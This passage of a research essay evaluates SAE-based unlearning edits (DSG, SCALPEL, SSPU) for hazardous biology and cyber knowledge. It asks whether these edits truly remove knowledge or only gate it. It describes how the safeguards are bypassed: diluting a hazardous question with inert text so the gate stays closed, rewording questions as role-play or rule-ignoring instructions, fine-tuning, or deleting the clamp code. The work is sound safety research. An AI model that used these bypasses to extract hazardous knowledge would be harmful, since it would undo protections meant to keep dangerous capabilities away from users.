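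Zeroing a latent is a gated edit because it changes nothing where the latent is inactive. The effect of projecting out a direction also depends partly on the input, while adding a fixed vector or a system prompt affects every input. If a latent edit does less damage than these methods, the reason may be that the encoder classifies inputs well, even if the decoder vector is no better.

The strongest evidence for this objection comes from Muhamed and colleagues' own ablation experiment. With the same latents, static clamping at strengths above 100 lowered MMLU accuracy, while DSG kept it above 99 percent. The input check therefore accounts for most of the avoided loss. Without the input check, choosing latents by squared activity instead of firing rate improved forgetting, lowering WMDP accuracy by a further 8 percent on average. But the input check could compensate for a less careful selection.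 In another test, the researchers searched the latents' published descriptions for "biology", took the top 20 and tuned the threshold. The resulting method still beat RMU and static clamping.

That result also suggests that the gate detects biology in general. DSG's test of side effects on the biology task included no biology questions, except where its questions on human ageing overlapped with biology. A student's question about how vaccines work might well open the gate, and the edit would then ruin the answer.

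Some evidence suggests that direction matters too. When Farrell, Lau and Conmy still applied the edit where the encoder activated the latents but replaced the decoder vectors with random ones, forgetting became much weaker in Gemma-2-2B but stayed the same in Gemma-2B. An added gate doesn't explain SCALPEL's advantage over the standard SAE, because both edits act only where their latents fire. But contrastive training changes the encoder and decoder together, and most of the measurements that explain its success concern which tokens activate the latents. Testing the contrastive encoder with random decoder vectors would separate the effects of the encoder and decoder.

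None of these four studies applied the same gate to neurons or to a plain learned direction. The closest experiments had other aims. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation* describes checking a model's activations before adding a steering vector, so that the model can be made to refuse only when the input contains hate speech, for example. The method needs no SAE, which shows that a gate can work with a plain learned direction. In GPT-2, zeroing residual coordinates only when their values fell within the target concept's range greatly reduced side effects.

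A case study by the research group Tilde tried to stop a model from using regular expressions (a notation for matching text) when it wrote software tests. It compared latents with directions from supervised probes, using each both to detect relevant inputs and to steer the model. Marks reports in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that the latents worked better. He was surprised by how few side effects they had, but suspected that the probes suffered from poor training data. He put the chance that the researchers had been unlucky with their data at about 30 percent. The result is encouraging for latents, but it concerns a coding habit that is easy to recognise. The detector and the steering direction also changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

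Researchers could test the objection directly by using the same gate for every method and changing only the edit it triggers. They could compare edits using latents, MLP neurons, a difference of means and a random vector of equal length on the same flagged inputs. Harmless biology questions that open the gate would be the most useful measure of side effects, because a precise edit could still do better on them than a crude one. If the random vector did as well as the latents on these questions, the SAE would be useful only as a topic detector.

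### Knowledge that the edit hides

An edit can also have few side effects because it does little to the target. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treats producing, understanding and translating a language as separate abilities. It reports that Gemma 3 stopped producing French after an edit but could still understand it. The researchers conclude that such edits change what the model tends to say, not what it knows.

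The usual comparison of side effects is misleading when one edit removes more knowledge than another. Suppose two edits both stop a model from writing French. One blocks the last step, where the model chooses its output language. The other erases French vocabulary and grammar, which also harms the model's reading of French quotations and perhaps its understanding of English words borrowed from French. If researchers test only whether the model writes French, the two edits have the same effect and the first has smaller side effects, even though it removes much less knowledge. That is fine if the aim is to keep a chatbot answering in English, but not if the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge that a user might extract in another way.

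Knowledge can also survive because of the gate itself, since the model keeps everything it knows on inputs that don't open the gate. In DSG, $\rho$ is the share of all input tokens that activate a chosen latent. Suppose the threshold is 10 percent, and a hazardous question has 100 tokens, 30 of which activate a chosen latent. On its own, the question has a $\rho$ of 30 percent and opens the gate. If a user places it after 900 tokens of text that activate no chosen latent, $\rho$ drops to 3 percent and the gate stays closed.

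Rewording the questions can expose hidden knowledge. Wang and colleagues rewrote the cybersecurity questions as hypothetical scenarios, role-play, short stories and instructions to ignore earlier rules. The model steered with one latent scored between 33 and 42 percent on these, up from 29.9 percent on the original questions. SSPU stayed at or below 25 percent. It is hard to judge how much knowledge came back without the unedited model's scores on the reworded questions, but the higher scores suggest that steering had suppressed answers the model could still give.

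Muhamed and colleagues ran a stronger test by fine-tuning edited models on the WMDP biology questions for ten epochs. The RMU model recovered quickly and eventually did better than an unedited model with the same fine-tuning, so changing the weights does not guarantee removal either. With DSG applied only after fine-tuning, the original model's accuracy rose slowly. With DSG active only during fine-tuning, accuracy stayed near chance for about six epochs, and using it both during and after extended this to seven. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that a model fine-tuned with DSG active had to build new circuits for the answers. It may also have learned slowly because the clamp hid most of the question from the later layers.

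Khoriaty and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can remove this protection by deleting the code that applies the clamp, which leaves the original model intact. SCALPEL has the same limit, and Zehavi and colleagues do not claim to erase the knowledge from the weights. They suggest using the selected latents to guide permanent weight changes, which is close to what SSPU does. To compare side effects fairly, researchers would have to match the methods on how much knowledge survives rewording and retraining, as well as on the exam score.
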